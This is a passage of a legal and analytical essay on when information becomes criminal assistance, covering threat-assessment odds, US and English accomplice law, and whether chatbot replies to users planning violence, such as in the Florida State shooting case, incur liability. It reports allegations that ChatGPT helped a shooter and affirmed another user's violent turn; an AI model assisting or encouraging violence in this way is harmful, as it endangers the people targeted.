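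Stated intent is the most direct evidence of the five, but people also state it when they are joking, writing fiction, exaggerating in anger, or confessing to unwanted thoughts that frighten them. "I could kill her" usually expresses annoyance. A statement is more serious if it describes a decision, and even more so if it fits the user's earlier questions. Paul's complaint that Laura ruined his life gives a possible motive but doesn't state an intention.

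### An invented calculation

Odds are one way to combine evidence of this kind. Odds of 1 to 1,000,000 mean that for every user who will attack someone, a million will not. Each new detail multiplies the odds by how many times more common it is among attackers than among other users. If 20% of attackers ask about a named former partner and 1% of other users do, the multiplier is 20.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Paul starts at odds of 1 to 1,000,000, and his last message goes further than before by saying he is going to hurt Laura.

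| Detail | Multiplier | Odds that he will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | – | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Named target | 20 | 1 to 50,000 |
| Place | 10 | 1 to 5,000 |
| Time | 10 | 1 to 500 |
| Stated intent | 100 | 1 to 5 |

Odds of 1 to 5 are a chance of one in six, which most people would find alarming. Without the stated intent, Paul's odds would be 1 to 500. Ruth's would be the same, since she also asks about a named person, his neighbourhood and his shift.

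The result of 1 to 5 is almost certainly too high, because the multiplication treats the details as independent. Harmless users who ask about a former partner also tend to ask about that person's neighbourhood and working hours. Ruth asks all three questions because she is afraid of Martin, and someone arranging to collect a child might ask all three as well. Once a user has asked the first question, the second and third are therefore weaker evidence than the multiplication assumes.

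The multiplier for place should therefore compare attackers and harmless users who have already asked about a former partner. Perhaps 40% of these attackers also ask about the neighbourhood, compared with 20% of these harmless users, which makes the multiplier 2 instead of 10. The multiplier for time might also fall to 2. The one for stated intent might fall to 25, because people who have spent an evening thinking about a former partner are more likely than other users to write something violent in anger. The total multiplier would then drop from 200,000 to 2,000, and the final odds would be 1 to 500 instead of the 1 to 5 given by the simple calculation.

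Almond and colleagues' survey shows the same effect with real data. They calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of violence for people who showed a behaviour with the odds for people who did not. Pathway behaviour had an odds ratio of 11.4 when it was alone in their statistical model, but only 3.95 when the model also included energy burst and novel aggression, because the same people often showed all three. The raw counts give separate odds ratios of about nine for each of the other two. Multiplying the three separate figures would give a combined odds ratio in the high hundreds, whereas the joint model gives about 40.

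Dependence between details can also make the odds too low when the separate figures are multiplied. Some details are harmless separately but rarely occur together in an innocent conversation, such as a stated wish to hurt someone followed by a question about when that person leaves work.

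## Where does American law separate information from assistance in a crime?

Threat assessors judge the person who may attack, while criminal law also applies to people who help him, including those who help only with words. Suppose Paul, in the invented example, rings the hospital and a receptionist tells him when the evening shift ends. She has done nothing illegal. But a friend who knows that Paul plans to attack Laura may be an accomplice if he finds out the time and tells Paul so that Paul can wait for her, even if he uses the same words as the receptionist.

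American courts reconcile such cases with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, by applying a few exceptions to free speech and the ordinary rules about accomplices. Judges and legislators made these rules for human speakers, and whether they extend to a chatbot's reply is a separate question.

### Speech integral to criminal conduct

The most important exception here is speech integral to criminal conduct, which the First Amendment does not protect because it is part of committing a crime. The exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City wanted an ice company to stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Union members picketed the company and cut its business by 85%, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co*. If the company had given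 in, it would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order against pickets who were peaceful and told the truth about their dispute. It reasoned that the Constitution does not protect speech used as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute." The justices did not explain how closely speech must be connected to a crime to be integral to it.

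For a long time the question hardly came up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* reproduces the introduction to a 2016 *Cornell Law Review* article by law professor Eugene Volokh. He found that the Supreme Court did not cite *Giboney* between 1991 and 2005, but cited it six times in the following decade. Three decisions since 2008 have made the exception clearer.

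In United States v. Williams (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against offering or requesting child sexual abuse images, holding that offers to take part in illegal transactions have no First Amendment protection. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a proposal to commit a crime from abstract advocacy of illegality. People may argue that a drug should be legal, for instance, but they may not offer to sell it. The offer is punishable even if the sale could not have taken place, as when the other party is an undercover officer.

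In United States v. Stevens (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The Court rejected the government's proposal that judges weigh the value of a type of speech against its harm, and said that unprotected speech falls into a few historic categories, including speech integral to criminal conduct. It said child sexual abuse images can be banned partly because the market for them is closely connected to the abuse needed to make them. The animal cruelty law was much broader and even covered some depictions of lawful hunting.

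United States v. Hansen (2023) comes closest to the problem of helpful information. Federal law makes it a crime to "encourage or induce" a noncitizen to enter or stay in the country unlawfully. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court narrowly interprets ban on “encouraging or inducing” immigrants to remain* (2023) explains that an appeals court had given those words their everyday meanings, which include inspiring someone with hope. Under that reading, a grandmother who told her grandson that she wanted him to stay might be a criminal. The Supreme Court read the law more narrowly, and according to the Reporters Committee's *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it now covers only the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts that the speaker knows to be illegal. Solicitation means asking someone to commit a crime, and facilitation means helping them do it.

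### What "integral" requires

*Speech Integral to Criminal Conduct*, Dixon's guide for North Carolina lawyers, quotes *Hansen*: "Speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value." Under this description, the speaker must intend to bring about an unlawful act, and the act must be a particular one. The friend who tells Paul about the shift meets both requirements, but a lecturer who tells an audience that hospitals are easy places to find people meets neither, even if a listener later misuses the remark.

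Volokh's 2016 article adds that the unlawful act must be something other than the prohibited speech itself. Without this condition the exception would be circular, because a city could make it a crime to criticise the mayor and then argue that every criticism was integral to that crime. Volokh found that many lower courts had made this mistake, for example when upholding limits on what psychotherapists may say to their clients.

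In a 2015 stalking case quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a federal court in Delaware rejected the circular interpretation. A North Carolina appeals judge, whom Dixon also quotes, wrote in 2019 that "there must be non-speech conduct to which the speech is integral." When a friend helps Paul with his plan, that conduct is the attack on Laura. The requirement is harder to meet when prosecutors charge someone with stalking over social media posts alone, because the posts are the alleged crime.

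Volokh argues that *Giboney* can justify restricting speech that helps to cause a separate crime, but that courts must still define each restriction narrowly so that it does not cover speech that informs or persuades people who will break no law. He also thinks solicitation should be punished no more harshly than the act solicited, an argument he repeats on The Volokh Conspiracy. *Hansen* did not resolve that point. According to the ACLU's *United States v. Helaman Hansen*, it remains open whether the government may prosecute people for soliciting or facilitating immigration violations that are only civil.

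### Incitement and true threats

Incitement is a separate exception with a stricter test. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. It held that the state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A call for violence at some indefinite time is therefore usually protected.

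If a man asks a friend to kill his wife next month, courts in practice treat the request as solicitation, and he can go to prison for it, even though next month is not imminent and *Brandenburg* would therefore seem to protect him. Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 *Stanford Law Review* article, explains the difference by the audience. Most people who hear a public speech in favour of violence will commit no crime, and they may take from it a criticism of society that they can act on lawfully. A friend chosen because he might be willing to kill is unlikely to hear a political message. Not every court has agreed, and Volokh cites a Michigan appeals court that overturned a solicitation conviction in the 1980s because of *Brandenburg*.

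Ronald Krotoszynski, another law professor, objects that free speech protection should not depend on which crime a prosecutor charges. His essay, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), uses the example of Henry II, the English king whose angry words led his knights to murder an archbishop. Prosecutors might fail to convict the king of incitement but would have a better chance with a charge of solicitation or conspiracy based on the same words. Krotoszynski wants judges to apply free speech principles to all of these charges.

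True threats are different because the harm they cause includes fear. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a man had sent a musician hundreds of unwanted messages over about two years. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. The speaker need not intend to carry out the threat, and the message need not help anyone commit a crime. A threat can therefore be punishable even if it contains no address, time or other useful fact.

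### Tax advice and a murder manual

The tax cases show general and specific help side by side. In United States v. Freeman (1985), Freeman ran seminars where he attacked the income tax and told people how to resist it. A jury convicted him of aiding and counselling false tax returns. The appeals court, in an opinion by future Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy, upheld two counts on which Freeman had helped people with false returns. It reversed the other twelve because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether his seminars were protected advocacy.

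Kennedy reasoned that free speech is no defence when the speaker's intent and words are so close to a crime, in time and purpose, that they become part of it. Helping with a particular return met this test, but a jury had to decide whether explaining a theory of tax resistance to a room full of people did. Volokh contrasts *Freeman* with *United States v. Dahlstrom*, in which the same appeals court had ruled two years earlier that the First Amendment protected advice on avoiding tax.

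In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual on contract killing from going to trial, even though the help it gave was general. A hired killer had bought the manual from Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher, and followed some of its advice when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. Relatives of the victims sued. The manual did not mention these victims, and Paladin had sold thousands of copies to people it knew almost nothing about.

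The decision depended heavily on Paladin's unusual concession that the court could assume it had intended to help criminals. Paladin conceded this to get an early ruling on the constitutional question. Few publishers would do the same, so *Rice* provides limited guidance about a manual whose publisher denies that intent. Paladin stopped selling the book and settled before trial, so no jury decided what it had actually intended.

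The appeals court also saw little value in the manual apart from its use to criminals. Volokh disagrees, since most of its readers were probably curious people or armchair adventurers. He also doubts that suppressing it did much good. When he searched the internet for his 2005 article, he found eight copies of the text, many probably posted by opponents of censorship rather than people who wanted to help murderers.

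### Services offered to everyone

The law of aiding and abetting makes people responsible for crimes they deliberately help others commit. It generally does not apply to a supplier that merely knows, as most do, that a few of its customers are criminals. A telephone company, for example, is generally not an accomplice even though it can be certain that somebody will use its network this week to arrange a burglary. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) restates the federal rule that an accomplice must take an affirmative step to further the crime and intend to help it happen. In a much-quoted phrase from 1938, Judge Learned Hand said that the accomplice must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

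*Smith & Wesson* compares two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times that amount of morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although officials had warned it that doctors who broke the law were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

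Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) was a civil case about an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's family argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the attack by doing too little to remove the group from their platforms, which they knew it used to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court ordered the claims dismissed. The companies had offered their services to everyone and had given the group no special treatment or advice. At most, they had failed to stop the group from using their platforms, and such a failure rarely makes someone an accomplice without a separate duty to act.

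The pharmacy knew who its customer was and encouraged his purchases, whereas the social media companies knew only that some of their more than a billion users were terrorists. A harder case is a supplier who knows that a particular customer is a criminal but treats him like everyone else. Mexico alleged something like this in *Smith & Wesson*, claiming that gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court doubted that ordinary sales to a known lawbreaker would be enough by themselves, but it did not need to decide, because Mexico had not plausibly shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were doing so.

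Two decisions from 2026 also favoured companies, though neither was about violent crime in the United States. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records a unanimous judgment for an internet provider whose customers had copied music illegally. Under the new test, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it actively encouraged infringement or offered a service "tailored" to it. A tailored service here means one without substantial lawful uses, rather than one fitted to a particular customer's plan.

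Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, she would have relied on ordinary aiding-and-abetting rules, as in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. Since *Cox* interprets copyright law, it does not replace those rules in criminal cases.

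The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) alleged much more specific help. They said Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed the Chinese government to identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), they lost because the Court held that federal judges may not create new claims under one of the two statutes involved, and that the other does not cover aiding and abetting. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether technology built for a known abuser counts as assistance.

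### Teaching someone who plans a bombing

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the United States Code, a federal statute enacted in 1999, deals directly with dangerous information. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* reproduces the text, which creates two offences.

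The intent offence, in paragraph (2)(A), applies to someone who teaches or publishes such information intending that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence. The audience can be the general public, and the speaker need not know anyone in it. In 2002 a website operator pleaded guilty to this offence.

The knowledge offence, in paragraph (2)(B), applies to someone who gives the information to a particular person, "knowing that such person intends" to use it for a federal crime of violence. The speaker does not have to want the crime to happen. Neither offence requires that anyone commit the intended crime.

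A person can gain the required knowledge during a conversation. In another invented example, Owen, a retired demolition engineer, answers emails from a stranger called Carl. Carl first asks how demolition crews protect the public, then how explosives work in general. Owen has no reason to suspect anything, and he commits neither offence by answering. In his third email, Carl writes that a federal office refused his claim and that he is going to bomb it. His fourth contains another technical question, no more alarming in itself than the earlier one about explosives. If Owen believes Carl's threat and answers anyway, he commits the knowledge offence, even if he adds that he hopes Carl will change his mind.

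A prosecutor would need the third email to prove that Owen knew what the information was for, because the fourth email and Owen's answer could prove only that he gave it to Carl. The third email does not make Owen's earlier answer criminal, since he must know the purpose when he gives the information. For the same reason, a human helper who answered Paul's question about the shift would not have committed a crime by answering, because Paul made his hostile remark later.

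Real messages are often less clear than Carl's. If he had written only that the people in the office would be sorry, Owen might have suspected a plan without knowing of one, and suspicion is not enough. But American courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In 2011 the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. If Owen thought Carl was probably planning an attack and told him to stop explaining his reasons, a jury might find that Owen knew of the plan.

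Section 842(p) is also narrow. It would not apply to a friend who told Paul when Laura finishes work, because that information has nothing to do with explosives. Prosecutors would have to use the general law of accomplices or a state offence. In New York, for example, a person commits criminal facilitation if they believe they are probably helping someone who intends a crime, and their help does aid a felony.

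### Volokh's proposal and its critics

Volokh thinks the knowledge offence in section 842(p) is constitutional and the intent offence is not. He accepts that there are plausible arguments for upholding the intent offence, which the Justice Department set out in a 1997 report. His view follows from his 2005 article, in which he considers the value of speech to the people who receive it. His conclusion may seem backwards, since criminal law usually treats intention as worse than knowledge.

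He proposes that the government should be able to restrict speech that substantially helps crime in three situations. The first is speech to a small audience when the speaker knows that these listeners will probably use it for a crime or to escape punishment. The second is speech with almost no lawful use, such as publishing other people's passwords. The third is speech that facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack, even if the speech also has real value. He is confident about the first and more tentative about the other two.

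Volokh's main example is a retired burglar whose friend asks how to get past a particular alarm. The burglar tells him, but says that the job is too dangerous and that he wants no share of the money. He knows his friend will use the answer to commit the crime, though he would prefer that he didn't. Volokh argues that the answer is just as useful to the crime, and just as worthless to anyone else, as if the burglar had wanted the break-in to succeed. A book about alarms is different because it also reaches locksmiths, householders and curious readers.

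Intent, however, can be hard to prove and easy to misjudge. Two people might post identical instructions online, one to help bombers and the other to protest against censorship. An intent test would make only the first post a crime, even though the same readers could use either copy. *The Freedom of Speech and Bad Purposes* (Volokh, 2019) extends this criticism to other areas of free speech law and concludes that tests based on a speaker's purpose are on balance unsound.

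Volokh also considers whether information about particular people or places should have less protection than general knowledge. He thinks it is no less valuable, since public debate often depends on names and details, but that restricting it is more likely to work. Methods of making weapons or drugs are already widely available, whereas very few people may know a password or the identity of a secret witness. The time a particular nurse leaves work falls in between, because her colleagues know it and a stranger may be able to figure it out.

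C. Edwin Baker, another First Amendment scholar, reached a similar result by different reasoning. He argued that telling fellow bank robbers about the bank's security is unprotected because it is a way of taking part in a violent project. Volokh replies that this does not explain why Baker would protect revolutionary speeches, which can also be a way of taking part in such a project. Baker's account still has the advantage of depending on the speaker's role in the crime, as accomplice law does. In *Criminal Conspiracy as Free Expression*, Redish and Downey (2013) question Volokh and Baker's shared premise that speech used to plan a crime has no First Amendment value.

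A more practical objection is that the law may punish too many people if knowledge alone is enough for liability. Someone who knows a friend always speeds and warns him about a police speed check is knowingly helping him break the law. Volokh would either limit liability for minor crimes to people who intend to help, or leave such cases to the good sense of prosecutors and legislators, which won't reassure anyone who doubts that prosecutors will be sensible.

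The proposal also goes further than federal accomplice law. The retired burglar doesn't want the burglary to happen, so he might well be innocent under Learned Hand's formula. Volokh claims only that the Constitution would allow a legislature to punish him. *Hansen* doesn't settle whether knowledge is enough, because the Court interpreted the law in that case as requiring purpose. The knowledge offence in section 842(p) is therefore less certain to be constitutional than Volokh suggests, although his argument for it seems stronger than the arguments against it.

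### Why detail is not the test

These rules depend on the speaker's state of mind and on some connection between the speech and a crime, and none of them sets a level of detail at which information becomes assistance.

| Rule | The speaker's state of mind | What else the government must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Intends to produce lawless action | The action is imminent and likely |
| True threats | Reckless about whether others will see a threat of violence | The words do convey such a threat |
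| Federal aiding and abetting | Intends to help a crime succeed | The speaker took a step to help, and someone committed the crime |
| Section 842(p), intent offence | Intends that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence | The speaker taught or distributed information of the kind covered |
| Section 842(p), knowledge offence | Knows that the recipient intends such a crime | The speaker gave that person the information |
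| New York criminal facilitation | Believes he is probably helping someone who intends a crime | The help did aid a felony |

A lookout who tells a burglar that the police are coming is an accomplice, even though the warning is one short fact that any passer-by could have noticed. A textbook on locks contains far more that a burglar could use, but its author is normally not liable. The hospital receptionist who gives Paul a precise time commits no crime because she doesn't know why he wants it.

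The contribution can also be small. In an 1894 Alabama case, a judge named Tally learned that his relatives had set out to kill a man and that someone had sent the man a warning by telegraph. Tally sent the operator a telegram saying not to deliver it. The state's highest court held that this could make him an accomplice even if the man would have died anyway, because it was enough that Tally had made the killing easier. Accomplice law therefore differs from a measure of uplift, which compares what someone achieved with what he could have done without the help. If the friend knowingly helps Paul by giving him the shift times, it is no defence that the times were on the hospital's website.

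Detail still matters as evidence of knowledge, because fitting help to a plan usually requires knowing something about the plan. A shopkeeper who sells a man a map may know nothing about him, but would struggle to claim ignorance if he also marked the victim's house, the quietest street and the time she gets home. The inference can fail when the person asking has hidden his purpose. Someone who believed Paul wanted to surprise Laura with flowers could give him very detailed help without committing a crime.

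### England and Wales

English law makes helping with a crime an offence in itself. Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which also applies in Northern Ireland, covers acts capable of encouraging or assisting an offence. Under section 44, the helper must intend to encourage or assist the offence, and foreseeing that result is not enough by itself. Section 45 requires only that the helper believe that someone will commit the offence and that the act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers helpers who believe that one of several offences will follow, without believing that it will be any particular one.

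The retired burglar would probably be guilty under section 45, since he expects his friend to use the advice. He could be guilty even if the friend backed out, because none of these offences requires anyone to commit the crime. Under American federal law, he would be an accomplice only if he intended to help and the burglary took place.

The Act also contains a defence of acting reasonably. Courts consider how serious the expected crime was, and what purpose and authority the defendant claims to have had. The defence lets an English jury weigh the circumstances of a particular conversation, whereas American judges more often decide in advance which categories of speech the government may punish. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression in Britain but permits proportionate restrictions to prevent crime, so an English defendant who knowingly advised a burglar would have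 little hope of a free speech defence.

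## Does the law treat a chatbot's reply as assistance?

In the invented example of Owen and Carl, Owen commits a federal crime if he answers Carl's last technical question after reading and believing Carl's statement that he is going to bomb a federal office. If Carl sends the same four messages to a chatbot and it answers them all, he gets the same help, but it is hard to find anyone who has committed Owen's crime. Although the chatbot has processed Carl's threat, the law does not recognise it as a person who can know or intend anything, and nobody who works for its maker has read the conversation.

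American companies can be guilty of crimes, usually because of what their employees do and know at work. A prosecutor would therefore have to find someone at the company whose state of mind fits the offence. Courts have decided very little about this problem, and most positions on it come from scholars or from lawyers in unfinished cases.

### Who has the knowledge?

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) imagine a user who asks a model for a manual on contract killing, follows it and kills someone. The facts resemble those of *Rice v. Paladin*, with an AI company in place of the publisher. But the victims' relatives in *Rice* could sue because Paladin had conceded that it meant to help criminals, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that.

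In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court refused to treat general awareness of terrorist users as help with a particular attack, which further weakens the case against the company. Henderson and colleagues conclude that the two decisions probably rule out liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases." Carelessness would not be enough, and even a company that knows its model sometimes gives advice useful to criminals is probably not aiding and abetting them. Henderson and colleagues expect a similar result for money-laundering advice, since that law also requires some knowledge or purpose.

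Henderson and colleagues describe two exceptions. The first could arise when AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers and then train it to produce more of the answers that score well. If a company told its raters to reward helpfulness and never excluded criminal requests, a rater might knowingly make the model better at helping with crime. Henderson and colleagues think such a lapse would be rare and would have to be provable. The second is when someone deliberately retrains a model for a harmful purpose.

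The company could argue in its defence that it did nothing, because its software answered automatically. Some copyright decisions treat an automatic response as the act of the user who asked for it. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to be less receptive to that argument here, because the company designed the system to answer, even if nobody there chose a particular reply. If they are right, the company has acted, but the prosecutor still lacks proof of its state of mind.

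Copyright law also shows how specific the knowledge may have to be. Courts have held that a video site's general awareness of pirated material is not enough, and that the site must know of particular infringements. By the same reasoning, OpenAI may know that some of its users are planning attacks without knowing about Carl. That reasoning would not apply if employees had read his conversation, as they read a flagged user's messages in the Tumbler Ridge case.

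### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, which is why a social network usually can't be sued over a user's post. The protection depends on who created the content, and a chatbot generally composes its own replies. Henderson and colleagues therefore doubt that Section 230 covers most chatbot replies, although some commentators disagree.

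They think the answer may vary with the design of the system. Courts have protected search engines that show short extracts from other people's pages, so a chatbot that only quoted existing text would have a good claim to immunity. One that paraphrased several pages would have a less certain claim. If Paul asked when Laura's shift ends and the reply quoted the hospital's website, Section 230 might well protect the company. The company's claim would be weaker if the chatbot combined the shift times with other facts to work out when she would reach her car, because nobody else had supplied that conclusion. A company may therefore lose its immunity when its chatbot fits help to a user's plan.

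Section 230 can reward the wrong design. A company that passes on other people's most dangerous pages word for word may be immune, but training a model on carefully written safe answers makes a company look more like the author of whatever the model produces. Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, so it matters mainly in civil suits and state-law cases.

### Is the reply protected speech?

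Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that the Constitution probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing. A program has no rights of its own, but its makers and users do. Its makers shape its answers through their choice of training data and feedback, somewhat as a newspaper's owners shape its coverage. Users produce their own speech with chatbots, and they also have a right to receive information. Volokh considers this right the strongest ground, and points out that dead authors have no constitutional rights either, yet Americans have a protected interest in reading Aristotle.

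First Amendment protection has exceptions. Volokh discusses defamation the most, but he thinks a chatbot's reply could equally fall under the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. He also thinks Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies, because the information comes from their own programs.

Peter Salib, another law professor, argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI output. In a passage Volokh quotes, Salib writes that AI companies are not trying to communicate their own message, since the point of a system like GPT-4 is "to be able to say essentially everything." Volokh replies that companies still train their models to favour some kinds of content and avoid others. Salib's point is a good argument against the companies' claim to be speakers but a weaker one against the claim based on users' rights, because people can learn from a text that nobody intended as a message.

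The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had exchanged messages with a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to go ahead. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reported that she found the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

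Conway left open whether such output can be speech. She wrote that she was not prepared to call it speech "at this stage", a qualification Goldman emphasises in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which is close to Volokh's main argument. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. The criticism seems fair, because she accepted a right to receive something she would not yet call speech.

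Conway's other rulings may matter more. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she held that the app could count as a product under product liability law and that the defendants owed a duty of care. She also let the mother pursue an aiding-and-abetting claim against Google. That claim was about Google's alleged help to Character Technologies, so it does not show that a chatbot's reply can aid a user's crime. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal and the case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

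### The answer to Carl

Carl's conversation is a good test of these positions because it closely fits the knowledge offence in section 842(p), the one Owen commits.

Under Henderson and colleagues' analysis, the company is not guilty unless somebody there knew about Carl. Volokh's view leads to the same result. He accepts punishment for knowingly helping a particular criminal, so a free speech defence would probably fail, but the prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge.

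The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* discusses accurate information that helps criminals. Volokh says the constitutional status of such information is unresolved. He thinks liability is possible for distributing it knowingly but unlikely for distributing it negligently. Laws that require a purpose of helping criminals would not apply to the company unless the responsible employees were trying to promote crime. The intent offence in section 842(p) is such a law, so it would be even harder to use against the company than the knowledge offence.

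Volokh also explains that a company could come to know about its program's output if a libel victim tells it that the program keeps producing a particular falsehood. If the company then takes no reasonable steps, it knows what it is spreading. That works for a repeated falsehood, but Carl's conversation happens only once, so someone would have to warn the company about him before the chatbot answered his fourth message.

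Salib's view would remove the company's constitutional defence, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the knowledge that the statute requires. The view would matter more for new laws, because Congress could require AI companies to block such answers whether or not anyone knew about the user, with less risk that courts would strike the law down. A judge who followed *Garcia* could leave the speech question open. Conway's rulings on products and duties of care would not help the prosecutor, because they concern civil claims.

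The argument about knowledge therefore matters more to Carl's case than the argument about speech. A prosecutor might answer it by claiming that the company knows whatever its chatbot processes. Henderson and colleagues would reject this, since they think the search for an AI's state of mind is largely fruitless. An email server also processes threats, and nobody would say that its owner knows about all of them. Unlike an email server, a chatbot can produce an accurate description of a user's plan. ChatGPT allegedly did something similar when it told Van Rootselaar that she had "bridged fantasy and reality." Even so, treating that output as the company's knowledge would be a large step for a criminal court.

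### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further than any of these scholars in April 2026, when he announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier acknowledged that applying this law to a language model was "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

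His comparison leaves out the state of mind required to convict a human adviser. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a principal must have had a conscious intent that the crime be committed. Someone who had answered all of Phoenix Ikner's questions that morning might well have become suspicious, but suspicion falls well short of intending a shooting. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) doubts that Ikner's questions should have raised alarms at all. That probably underrates how alarming the last morning's questions were in combination, but a murder charge against a human adviser would still be far from certain.

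The prosecutors would then have to connect the crime to the company. They subpoenaed more than two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police, along with organisation charts and lists of employees. These records may show what people at OpenAI knew in general and how they chose to respond, but are less likely to show that anybody knew about Ikner before the shooting.

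The investigation does not appear to have led to charges. In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed legislation to punish corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The penalties include heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship, or supervision by an outsider (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Uthmeier may want penalties better suited to companies, which can't go to prison, or he may doubt that the present law covers them. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, so legislators would have to decide whose knowledge counts when a chatbot "engages" in one. Requiring an employee to know about the user's plan would add little to the present law, but if no knowledge were required, a company could be guilty because its detector had missed one conversation among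 billions.

### The civil suits

Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In September a federal judge sent the case back to a state court, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Later that month, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, Law360 reported in *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

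Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The alleged harms include assisting with violence or failing to discourage it. Florida's suit also relies on consumer protection law. A state that argues this way avoids most of the difficulty about knowledge, because it can focus on what OpenAI told the public and does not have to show that anyone there knew of Ikner's plan. But the court could find that OpenAI misled its customers without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies were assistance.

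The victims' suits in federal court come closer to that question. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them. In one motion, it argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a motion against three of the suits, it also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow of one victim has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

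The argument about factual information is weak by itself, since a lookout's warning to a burglar is factual too. OpenAI has a much stronger position when it adds that nobody at the company knew.

The argument about third-party crime depends partly on how foreseeable the crime was. Henderson and colleagues think a person who manipulates a model into harmful output may take over responsibility from its maker, and that this is more likely the more he has altered the system. Ikner seems only to have asked questions, so that version of the argument helps OpenAI less.

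Whether ChatGPT is a product may matter most to the victims, because a product liability claim can succeed if a design was unsafe, without proof that anyone knew of a particular user's plan. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. Conway's ruling two years later helps the victims, but a different federal court in Florida is hearing their cases and does not have to follow it.

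| Question | What a court has decided | What remains argument |
|---|---|---|
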